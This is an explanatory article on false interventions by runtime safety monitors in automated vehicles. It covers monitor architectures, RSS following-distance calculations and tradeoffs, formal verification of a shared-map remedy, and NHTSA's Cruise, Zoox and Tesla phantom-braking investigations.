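# False interventions by safety monitors: what they cost and how they trade against missed hazards

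## What does a safety envelope do, and when is its intervention false?

A safety envelope is the set of states or actions within which an automated system may operate. Its limits might include a driverless car's minimum distances to other road users or an aircraft's minimum height above the terrain. A separate component, the monitor, checks these limits while the system runs. The monitor is usually far simpler than the system it checks, and it can override that system by braking the car, pulling up the aircraft or handing control to a person. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that such monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants. Developers of self-driving cars use them to reduce how much they must trust machine-learned software.

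Any such override is an intervention, and an intervention is false when the situation would have ended safely without it. A false intervention is usually called a nuisance trip or spurious trip in industry, and phantom braking on the road.

### The doer, the monitor and the fallback

Suppose a car is travelling down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a van has stopped ahead in its lane. Several times a second a planner, a program that has learned to drive from data, proposes a path for the next few seconds. The planner is the doer, the part that performs the task. Before a path reaches the steering and brakes, the monitor checks it against one rule, that the car must always have room to stop short of whatever is in front of it. If the path breaks the rule, a fallback takes over, in this case a program that only brakes the car to a standstill.

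In an invented example, the rule assumes half a second of delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car covers 7.5 metres during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 metres, while braking, so the rule requires roughly 26 metres of clear road. If the planned path has the car start braking 32 metres from the van, at a moderate 4 m/s², the car stops nearly 4 metres short. The required distance shrinks as the car slows, so the path never breaks the rule and the monitor does not intervene. If the planner has missed the van and proposes to hold 15 m/s, the monitor rejects the path when the gap reaches 26 metres, and the fallback brakes.

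A safety envelope must intervene well before contact. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car approaching a wall. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system's brakes or engines can keep it within the rules forever. In units where the hardest possible braking equals 1, the highest safe speed at distance *d* from the wall is √(2*d*). A sound envelope sets its limit at or below this speed at every distance.

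This arrangement predates learned controllers and goes by many names. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the earlier 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the older design's envelope. For automated driving, Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that a working group of the industry network The Autonomous compared candidate architectures and found that the most suitable ones all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback.

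### Why designers want it

Safety envelopes are attractive mostly because of what engineers have to prove. Safety standards give each safety function an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must build it and how rarely it may fail dangerously. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers assign each hazardous event an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) based on the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and how controllable the event is.

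High grades are expensive. Chow and colleagues put NASA's flight software at over $1,000 per line, against $10 to $50 for conventional code. A mathematical proof of correctness costs even more. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took about 200,000 hand-written lines and 25 to 30 person-years. A large neural network may not reach a high grade at any price, because nobody can write a precise specification of what a perception network should output for every image. Chow and colleagues add that the proof tools available to them could not handle deep networks anyway. Test driving is also impractical, because by the estimate they cite, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers.

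Designers therefore shift the burden of certification away from the autonomy algorithms. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) saw significant challenges in certifying the algorithms behind high-level autonomy, but thought it feasible to separate those functions from simpler safety functions and apply existing methods to the simpler ones. A later patent, *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), allows the autonomy components to fail arbitrarily, even maliciously, while higher-integrity "safety gates" uphold the safety requirements. If the gates work as intended, the monitor and the fallback need a high integrity level, but the learned doer can have a low one or none.

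A safety envelope also shortens the safety case, which *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The core of the argument becomes that the monitor stops any unsafe proposal from the planner and the fallback brings the car to a safe state. Developers can then retrain the planner every month without redoing that part of the safety case.

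All this holds only under demanding conditions. The monitor has to check everything that could go wrong. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a monitor that checks a path only for collisions and so allows one that exceeds the grip of the tyres. The doer and the monitor also have to be independent enough not to fail together, which Fraunhofer calls a key challenge. Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a monitor.

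### The monitor now decides how often the system works

When every path has to pass the monitor, a better planner doesn't help in situations where the monitor rejects its paths. The monitor therefore limits availability, the share of the time or of the tasks in which the system performs its function. Koopman and colleagues observe that in earlier doer/checker designs, the checker shut down the whole function when the doer misbehaved. That may suit a machine that is safe when switched off, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Their remedy is a second channel that can carry out a reduced mission, as the fallback does in the driving example. This reduces the loss of availability but doesn't eliminate it, because a passenger whose car has braked to a halt still hasn't reached the destination.

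SafeTRANS's *Workshop on Automated Driving Challenges* (2019), a report on a 2018 workshop, says that safety requires virtually no missed hazards and functionality requires very few false alarms. Chow and colleagues call a monitor "sound" if it ensures safety across a wide range of typical conditions and "honest" if it intervenes only when necessary. They point out that a monitor that never lets the car move is perfectly sound and one that never intervenes is perfectly honest, so either requirement is trivial to meet alone. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be sound, honest and simple enough to verify all at once. This is a judgement about how hard perception is, not a theorem, but it explains why the problem persists, since the simplicity that lets the monitor reach its integrity level also makes it crude.

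Each time the monitor checks a path, one of four things happens.

| | Carrying on would have been dangerous | Carrying on would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervenes | Correct intervention | False intervention |
| Monitor stays silent | Missed detection | Correct silence |

An intervention that comes too late should be counted as a missed detection. Chow and colleagues, for example, do not consider automatic emergency braking generally sound, because it may brake too late to prevent the collision.

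A car's instrument readings alone do not show which cell of the table applies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up log. In one entry, the car is doing 14.9 m/s, 23.1 metres from an object and closing on it at 7.5 m/s, and the monitor correctly intervenes. In the next, the figures are 14.8 m/s, 22.4 metres and 7.3 m/s, and the intervention is false. Two entries later, at 14.5 m/s, 20.9 metres and 7.3 m/s, the monitor allows the path and misses a real danger. The readings barely differ, so telling the entries apart requires knowing whether the doer's proposal would have violated the safety condition if the car had followed it.

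Records also need to distinguish false interventions from missed detections. Salako and Muhammad imagine 50,000 checks with two of each. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. Their paper's main result is that such coarse data can support dangerously optimistic reliability claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

### Three meanings of "false"

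People use the word for at least three different events, and the remedies have little in common.

In the simplest case, the monitor reacts to an object that does not exist. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, picks up reflections from snowflakes, so a monitor that does not filter out snow may register an obstacle and brake on an empty road. The error is in how the monitor detects its surroundings, so the fix is to improve the sensing.

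In an overreaction, the van is really there, but the monitor responds more strongly than necessary. Suppose slowing from 15 to 12 m/s would have been enough, but the fallback can only brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues mention that passengers in this kind of car may find the interventions abrupt, and they describe an alternative monitor that picks the safe command closest to the doer's. Overreaction fits the table badly. If the planner had missed the van, some intervention was necessary, so the event counts as correct even if the driver behind could not stop in time, and a tally of false interventions will omit that collision.

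An intervention can also be false because the rule itself is too pessimistic. If the van's rule assumes wet-road braking of 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the required distance grows from 26 metres to about 36. On a dry day, the monitor then triggers the fallback about a quarter of a second before the planner would have started braking adequately on its own. The sensors were right and the monitor met its specification, so an engineer will find no malfunction. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the known drawbacks of monitoring: overly conservative criteria can cause unnecessary remedial action, or even instability, in a system that would otherwise have stayed safe and stable.

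Some of this pessimism comes from the mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues note that for complex systems, the safe sets engineers can compute in advance may be much smaller than the largest safe set that exists. A monitor using the smaller set will intervene in safe states that lie outside it. Of the three kinds of false intervention, this is the only one that designers cannot remove without changing the rule on which the safety case rests.

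### The alternative nobody sees

All of these definitions depend on what would happen if the monitor did not intervene. When it doesn't intervene, the car follows the proposed path and the recorded data show whether that path was safe. When it does, the car leaves that path, so the data no longer show this directly. The car can end up stopped and undamaged whether the intervention was correct or false, so, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that braking was necessary.

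Assessors have to reconstruct the branch that did not happen, and Salako and Muhammad describe several attempts. Terrosi and colleagues worked in simulation, where the problem is easiest. They recorded runs of the controller and then replayed them with the monitor switched on, which gave them both branches. For Waymo's cars on public roads, Schwall and colleagues simulated the trajectories the cars would have followed, and in some cases how other road users would have responded. In the Safety Pilot, a large American field trial of cars that exchange signals with each other, evaluators used video and instrument data recorded ten times a second to sort valid alerts from false and missed ones. Only Terrosi and colleagues observed the alternative directly, and their cars were simulated. The Waymo method depends on a model of how people drive. Salako and Muhammad accept that such a simulation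 may not be definitive, but they take the labels as given in their own statistics.

Even with a perfect reconstruction of what would have happened, it can be unclear which interventions to count as false. The monitors that Duracz and colleagues describe estimate the probability that the system will enter an unsafe region, and act when it passes a threshold. If the threshold is one in ten, the estimates are exact, and the monitor always acts just as the threshold is reached, nine in ten of its interventions will be false, judged by what would have happened without them. Yet the monitor is working as designed, and many people would think a one-in-ten chance of a crash worth braking for. The wet-road rule raises the same difficulty. Even if the road is wet and the tyres can give only 4 m/s², the planner might have braked in time, which would make the intervention false by outcome. But to avoid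 intervening, the monitor would have had to rely on the planner to brake.

Auto GCAS is a system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives towards the ground. Its designers counted a recovery as free of nuisance if it came after the point when an alert pilot would have acted. To find that point, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground from various angles and speeds and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. This produced a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last instant at which the aircraft could still escape. The test doesn't require deciding whether a given dive would have ended in a crash, but it does require a trained person whose judgement can serve as the standard. It measures only whether the monitor acted too early for that person, not whether it needed to act at all.

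## Why do monitors intervene when there is no danger?

A monitor detects the objects around the vehicle, predicts how they will move and compares the result with a rule before it intervenes. A false intervention can start at any of these three steps. A fourth cause is that the monitor and the doer build separate pictures of the scene. The monitor's picture is usually coarser, so a safe path can look unsafe in it. In all four cases, an observer sees the same thing, a car braking for no visible reason. US regulators have investigated this kind of braking in Tesla, Cruise and Zoox vehicles.

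### Sensing errors

Radar measures distance from the echo of a radio signal, and the echo doesn't always come from something in the car's path. A steel bridge over the road returns a strong echo, and many automotive radars measure height too poorly to show that the car will pass underneath. A signal can also bounce off a guardrail on its way to another car, and the radar then places that car where the road is empty. In a camera image, a dark shadow across the lane can resemble a solid object.

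Adding a sensor to catch missed hazards can cause more false interventions. Many emergency-braking systems use the same sensors as the main driving system and so share its blind spots. *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an earlier design that covered the blind spots with a dedicated sensor and a small, simple computer. It reacted quickly but was oversensitive and frequently braked unnecessarily.

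Even a tiny error rate adds up because monitors check so often. A car's monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check had an independent one-in-a-million chance of reporting an object that isn't there, the car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Requiring two detections in a row would remove nearly all of these random errors, but it would delay braking by a tenth of a second, or 3 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h). It would also do little to stop the monitor from mistaking a bridge for an obstacle, because the bridge returns an echo at every check.

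*Increasing Resilience of Automated Vehicles Against Misperception* (2024) considers whether software could automatically rewrite a monitor's trigger condition to keep false alarms below the rate society accepts while catching as many real dangers as possible. It adds that reaching an extremely low error rate and proving that a system has reached it are separate and very hard problems.

Makers of automatic emergency braking have mostly responded to the risk of false interventions by making their systems brake late. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a proposal from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explains that these systems wait until a collision is at most about two seconds away. Sudden hard braking for a "ghost" vehicle that isn't there could cause a rear-end crash, so manufacturers tune the systems to make this extremely rare and accept that they will miss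 more real vehicles.

### Wrong predictions

Late braking also requires very little prediction. A typical emergency-braking system divides the distance to the car in front by the speed at which the gap is closing, in effect predicting that both cars will hold their speed. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, one car follows another at 10 m/s while the front car is doing 9.99 m/s. A system that brakes when this calculation gives two seconds to a collision won't brake until the gap is 2 centimetres. It will rarely brake without cause, but it will brake far too late if the front car brakes.

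A monitor that acts earlier has to predict more, and people often don't do what it predicts. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s and is 3 metres from the car's lane. The monitor predicts that she will keep walking and reach the lane in two seconds, so it brakes. She stops at the kerb, as she had intended. The monitor braked unnecessarily because its prediction was wrong, even though the sensors located her correctly and the rule about pedestrians in the lane was reasonable.

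A monitor can consider everything another road user could do instead of relying on a single guess. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that calculate every place another vehicle might occupy and check whether the planned path crosses any of them. However, the range of possible positions grows with the square of time. If a nearby car could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions span 5.5 metres after one second and about 50 metres after three. A path that crosses any part of that range at that time fails the check, even though the car will be in only one place.

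Designers therefore leave some behaviour out. Hoffmann and colleagues cite work that excludes unrealistic or illegal manoeuvres. This reduces false interventions, but only by assuming that nobody will make those manoeuvres. At the other extreme, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that traffic would be permanently gridlocked if cars treated every parked vehicle as certain to be hiding a child about to run out.

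### The worst case in a following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017, deals with prediction by fixing the worst case in advance. Its developers want a car to prepare for events that are unexpected but reasonable and to ignore the unreasonable ones. The best-known rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

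d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The symbols mean:

- d is the minimum distance between the two cars, which RSS sets to zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- t is the response time, from the moment the front car starts braking until the rear car does.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
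- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

In the formula, the gap the rear car needs at the start is its own stopping distance minus the front car's. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. It travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The rear car doesn't react for t seconds and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that time. It covers v_r·t + a·t²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·t. It then brakes at b_min and needs another (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) to stop.

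Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If the rear car can only be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², the terms are 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, so the minimum distance is about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds. If it can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the third term halves and the distance falls to about 21 metres, or 0.7 seconds. At any gap between 21 and 83 metres, a monitor using 4 m/s² would intervene and one using 8 m/s² would not, even though the scene on the road is identical.

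The lower value appears in published work. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, repeats a published example with b_min = 4 m/s², a response time of 0.3 seconds and a = 2 m/s². At 30 m/s, those values require a gap of about 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds. There is no settled set of values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its own values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

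Koopman and colleagues mention a two-second rule of thumb in driver-assistance systems, which gives a gap of 60 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Traffic counts suggest that people drive closer than that. A busy motorway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds, though usually at speeds somewhat below 108 km/h. Allowing for a car length of 5 metres, the average gap is about 1.6 seconds. That average includes long empty stretches between groups of cars, so many drivers must follow more closely. A monitor using the 83-metre rule would therefore flag much ordinary driving, while one using the 21-metre rule would allow most of it.

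Ordinary driving isn't necessarily safe. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, undertook its study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because accidents due to insufficient distance were increasing. A monitor that intervenes at a one-second gap may be responding to a real risk. But the car in front will rarely brake at its limit, so nearly every such intervention will be false by outcome.

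### How the margins compound

Engineers choose pessimistic values because they rarely know the true ones. Koopman and colleagues list reasons the rear car might brake worse than expected, including worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres and a splash of water from a puddle. The front car might brake better than expected if its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Each possibility justifies adding some margin. The table shows how the RSS distance changes as an engineer adds one margin after another, with both cars at 30 m/s.

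| Assumptions | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Response time 0.5 s, rear car not accelerating, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 15 m | 0.5 s |
| Rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² while responding | 21 m | 0.7 s |
| Rear car may also brake at only 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| Response time may also be 1 s | 111 m | 3.7 s |
| Front car may also brake at 10 m/s² | 123 m | 4.1 s |

The final distance is eight times the first. If the engineer made each of the four changes alone, starting from 15 metres, they would add about 6, 56, 15 and 11 metres, or 89 in total. Together they add 108, because the margins multiply each other in the formula. A longer response time gives the rear car longer to accelerate, and weaker brakes then need more road to remove the extra speed.

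If each of the four pessimistic values is right one time in a hundred, and the four are independent, all of them will be right together one time in 100 million. A reviewer who checks the values one at a time might find each one sensible and still approve a rule that is almost always far too cautious.

Braking conditions for the front and rear cars aren't independent. Rain that weakens the rear car's braking usually weakens the front car's too, so a rule that assumes poor grip behind and good grip in front describes an unusual situation. It can happen, though. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on cleared tyre tracks in snow while the car behind, slightly to one side of them, is on ice. They calculate that with both cars at 25 m/s, a rear car on ice behind a leader on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre, or 20 seconds of driving. They concede that nobody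 could enforce such a distance in ordinary conditions, and propose switching between sets of assumptions as conditions change.

Although this formula can be far too strict in most traffic, it can also be slightly too lenient in an unusual case. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision while both are still moving. If the front car in the example can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car would need a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid hitting the front car before its own better brakes took effect. Koopman and colleagues found this flaw and added a correction.

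### What large distances do to traffic

If 5-metre-long cars all kept the 83-metre distance at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) reported earlier findings that RSS leads to long following distances and makes traffic less efficient.

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested whether a less cautious version of RSS would help. They took 6,146 episodes of one car following another on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes, and replaced the rear car's human driver with automated controllers that applied RSS. The original rule assumes that the rear car might accelerate as hard as possible during the response time. Their main change was to use the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, if that was positive. They also added a gap to keep when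 both cars are stopped. In the worked example above, the first change would reduce the distance needed by a car at constant speed from 83 metres to 71.

With the modified rule, the cars drove faster on average, left smaller gaps and accelerated more comfortably. RSS also made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. For most of them, one of the modified controllers raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 seconds to 4.08, and the other raised it from 1.53 to 3.44. This is decent evidence that at least one of the margins in RSS hinders driving more than its safety benefit justifies. However, the new rule made the cars' acceleration less stable, so Hassanin and colleagues also had to modify the controllers, which makes it harder to credit the rule alone. Speeds and gaps also don't measure how many interventions were false. And the episodes were all car-following, so they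 don't test what happens when another driver moves into the gap.

Cut-ins matter because drivers are more likely to move into a long gap. Suppose a car is keeping 83 metres behind another, both at 30 m/s, and a third car moves into the middle of the gap at the same speed. The rear car now has 39 metres in front of it, so its monitor intervenes at once, although no two cars are getting closer. If the rear car slows to 2 m/s below the new car's speed, it needs 22 seconds to restore the 83-metre gap, and another car may move in before then.

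*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models the effect on a whole road. When half the cars were automated and human drivers took advantage of them by cutting in, the road had less capacity than with no automated cars. The size of the loss depends on how long each cut-in disturbs the traffic behind. The main results assume 20 seconds, which is far longer than the manoeuvre itself and includes the time the following car takes to recover its gap. With 10 seconds, the loss was still statistically significant. The model covers aggressive cut-ins in front of automated cars generally, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the loss RSS would cause.

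The danger of a cut-in also depends on factors that a distance rule ignores. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a different kind of monitor on six pairs of scripted highway cut-ins. In each pair, the other car followed exactly the same path relative to the automated car, and the only difference was whether the neighbouring lane was open or blocked by another car. The monitor raised the alarm in all six cases with a blocked lane and in none of the six with an open one. A rule based only on the distance to the car in front would have treated both cases in each pair alike. The sample is tiny, and withholding the alarm is justified only if the planner will actually use the open lane.

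Recent tests suggest that very cautious driving is common in at least some automated vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) graded test runs, including cut-ins, on a five-step scale from "Aggressive" to "Ultra-Conservative". In one analysis, 98 of 108 runs fell into the most cautious grade, but in another only 20 of 108 did. These figures are not counts of false interventions, because the grades cover the whole vehicle's behaviour and a planner can be overly cautious even without a monitor.

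### A monitor with a coarser picture

False interventions can occur even when the sensors work, everyone behaves as predicted and the rule's safety margin is not excessive. Suppose a car has to pass between a parked van and a wall. The gap is 2.9 metres wide, and the car needs 2.3 metres, including clearance on each side. The planner measures the gap accurately and plans a path through it. For simplicity, the monitor divides the road into cells half a metre wide and marks a whole cell as occupied if anything touches it. Depending on where the cell boundaries fall, there may be only four free cells across the gap. They total 2 metres, so the monitor rejects the path.

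*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a false intervention caused by an imprecise map. The doer, which the paper calls the commander, uses its sensor data to map the free space around the car and plans a trajectory through it. The monitor makes its own map, and a checker passes the trajectory on only if all of it lies inside the monitor's free space. In the paper's example, the monitor draws the outline of an obstacle less precisely than the commander does, so the checker rejects a safe trajectory that crosses the edge of that outline.

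Their remedy is to share the monitor's map with the commander before it plans. The commander then plans only within the space that both maps show as free, so the checker will accept its trajectory. Mehmed and colleagues argue that a faulty map from the monitor can't lead a working planner into an unsafe trajectory, because combining the maps this way can only remove free space from the commander's own map. This is their answer to the concern that sharing information could undermine the independence of the two channels.

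They tested the idea with a mathematical proof. They described an ideal driving system that never fails and a real one whose parts can fail, then used model-checking software to compare the outputs. The commander could fail in any way, the monitor's map could be wrong and the checker could stop producing output, but only one of the three could fail at a time. The proof used k-induction, which first shows that a property holds in the system's first k states, and then that whenever it holds for k states in a row, it also holds in the next one. Together, these two steps prove that the property always holds.

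Without the shared map, Mehmed and colleagues' proof worked only if they assumed that the checker accepts every trajectory from a fault-free commander, which means assuming there are no false interventions. They considered this barely achievable without coordination, because the two channels differ in their sensors, algorithms and clocks. With the shared map, they could drop the assumption and prove that if the commander is working, the system behaves like the ideal one unless the monitor is faulty. If the monitor is faulty, the system produces either no trajectory or a different safe one. The formal model covered five of their six failure scenarios, and they argued informally for the sixth, in which the checker stops producing output. An expert needed less than a month to build the model, and a laptop could check it in seconds.

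The proof concerns the logic of the architecture and treats "sensor data" and "free space" as abstract symbols, so it gives no rate of false interventions before or after the change. *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Mehmed, 2020), includes the idea in a broader monitoring design and describes a prototype on automotive-grade hardware. The results were promising enough to start an industrial project.

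A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the overlap contains a usable trajectory whenever both channels are working. This assumption fails in the example of the van and the wall, where the overlap is 2 metres wide and the car needs 2.3, so the planner has to stop or find another route. The checker rejects nothing, so a log would contain no false intervention, yet the car hasn't passed through a gap that was wide enough. Mehmed and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. In their illustration, the combined map blocks three of four lanes and the car has to move to the far left, which may be less comfortable. The car behind still benefits, because a planner given the restriction in advance can slow down gradually, whereas a rejected trajectory may lead to sudden braking.

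## How often does unnecessary braking cause crashes and injuries?

When a car brakes suddenly for no reason, it mostly endangers whoever is behind it. The best public evidence on how often this leads to a crash comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which has closed its investigations into braking by Cruise, Zoox and Tesla vehicles. It linked the two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Zoox, to 14 crashes and seven injuries. About 25,900 Teslas had reports of unexpected braking, but NHTSA did not identify any crashes.

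The agency examined each vehicle's driving software as a whole. Its summaries don't distinguish a monitor's false interventions from a planner's excessive caution, but both pose the same danger to a motorcyclist behind the car.

### Braking with someone close behind

NHTSA opened the Cruise case in December 2022 after three reports of rear-end collisions. In each, a Cruise vehicle with a safety driver had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. NHTSA closed the case in August 2024. In the closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), its Office of Defects Investigation counted 7,632 hard-braking events in a fleet of 1,194 vehicles. It determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused an injury.

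Many of the 7,632 events may have been justified. The count includes any braking that passed certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake. The ten crashes amount to one per 763 events, but the risk from an unnecessary event could be much higher. If only a tenth of the events were unnecessary and all ten crashes followed those, there would be one crash per 76 unnecessary events.

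NHTSA found no crashes or injuries among the incidents it analysed in which vehicles had become immobilised, a separate problem that the agency studied in the same case. A Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal applied that finding to all the incidents NHTSA had analysed, although the same report later mentions the ten crashes.

In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the company gave three causes for the unexpected braking:

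- The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely.
- The sensors could lose precision when that person was very near.
- The software could react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the person behind.

The first two causes are particularly dangerous because the person who triggers the false alarm is also the one most likely to hit the car if it brakes. For example, if the software brakes because it wrongly expects a cyclist behind the car to cross its path, it makes a collision with that cyclist more likely.

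Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. In February 2024 it gave the agency data that it said showed its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The recall report doesn't include those data, so outsiders can't check the comparison. NHTSA had also collected information from five other operators of automated vehicles, but its closing summary doesn't compare the companies. Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request to settle the case, after it had already replaced the software involved. It identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, two fewer than NHTSA's total.

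The Zoox case began with two motorcycle crashes, which Zoox described in a chronology for the regulator. Both involved test vehicles with a safety driver. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist behind a Zoox vehicle accelerated, apparently to overtake it. The Zoox software braked harder than necessary for a cyclist alongside, and the motorcycle hit the back of the vehicle. On 28 April in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes went around other traffic and came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle, moving from its left side to its right. The software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the vehicle.

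In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA determined that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users. Three of the collisions caused injuries. The investigation covered 258 vehicles and closed in March 2025.

Zoox tentatively concluded that neither issue was a defect or an unreasonable safety risk, because the situations were unlikely and the severity was low. It had taken temporary measures the day after each crash, and it then updated the software in July 2024 for the test vehicles and in November for the driverless ones. It reported no recurrence of either problem after 28 April, but still filed a recall for the old software because of NHTSA's position. The lack of further crashes is encouraging, but two crashes are too few to show how much the update reduced the risk.

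### Thousands of Tesla reports and no identified crash

The Tesla investigation covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after a rise in complaints that the cars slowed suddenly while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or Tesla's cruise control was on. The cars' automatic emergency braking is a separate system that runs whether or not the driver uses these features.

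NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers reported sunny conditions and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone.

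Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaints also rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories, so some of the later decline may reflect declining public attention.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety-related defect.

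### How much room the driver behind loses

A simple calculation helps explain why so many sudden slowdowns could occur on highways without an identified crash. Suppose the driver behind copies the front car's braking exactly, but T seconds later. Once both cars have settled at the lower speed, the rear car has spent T seconds longer than the front car at the old speed. The gap has therefore shrunk by

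gap lost = T × speed lost

At 30 m/s (67 mph) and with a delay of 1.5 seconds, the gap behind a car shrinks by 10.5 metres if the car slows by 7 m/s (about 16 mph). If the car stops completely, the gap shrinks by 45 metres, which is the whole of a 1.5-second gap at that speed. The slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph in the Tesla complaints would shrink it by about 7 to 13 metres, so a driver following one second behind, with a gap of 30 metres, would keep more than half of it. The gap shrinks less if the Tesla driver presses the accelerator quickly, because the formula assumes that the lower speed lasts at least T seconds.

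A full stop can cause a crash even at city speeds. Suppose a motorcyclist is riding at 10 m/s (22 mph), one second behind a car that brakes to a standstill for no reason. She is 10 metres behind the car, but if she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she travels 15 metres before she starts braking. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², she hits the car at nearly 8 m/s.

The formula also assumes that the rear vehicle starts at the same speed as the front one and can brake as hard. Neither motorcyclist in the Zoox crashes was following at a steady speed. A rider who is travelling 3 m/s faster than the car ahead loses another 4.5 metres of the gap during a 1.5-second delay before braking.

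This fits the difference between Tesla and the robotaxi companies but doesn't prove what caused it. NHTSA's summaries don't give the speed lost in each Cruise or Zoox crash. Reporting rules could also explain part of the difference. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes with automation engaged or shortly after its use, and for robotaxis it initially covered almost any physical contact. A Tesla crash could be missed if nobody connected it with the car's braking.

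The three investigations also counted different things.

| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| Main count | 7,632 hard-braking events, necessary or not | 4 collisions | About 25,900 vehicles with reports |
| Crashes | 10 | 4 | None identified |
| Injuries | 4 | 3 | None identified |
| Outcome | Recall, August 2024 | Recall, March 2025 | Closed June 2026, no recall |

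These figures can't be used to calculate comparable rates. The Tesla total is about 3.7% of the vehicles covered, but it counts each car once no matter how often it braked, and it leaves out drivers who never complained. The Cruise total includes every event above the thresholds. None of the summaries gives the distance driven, and companies don't have to report it, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

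### Injuries without a collision

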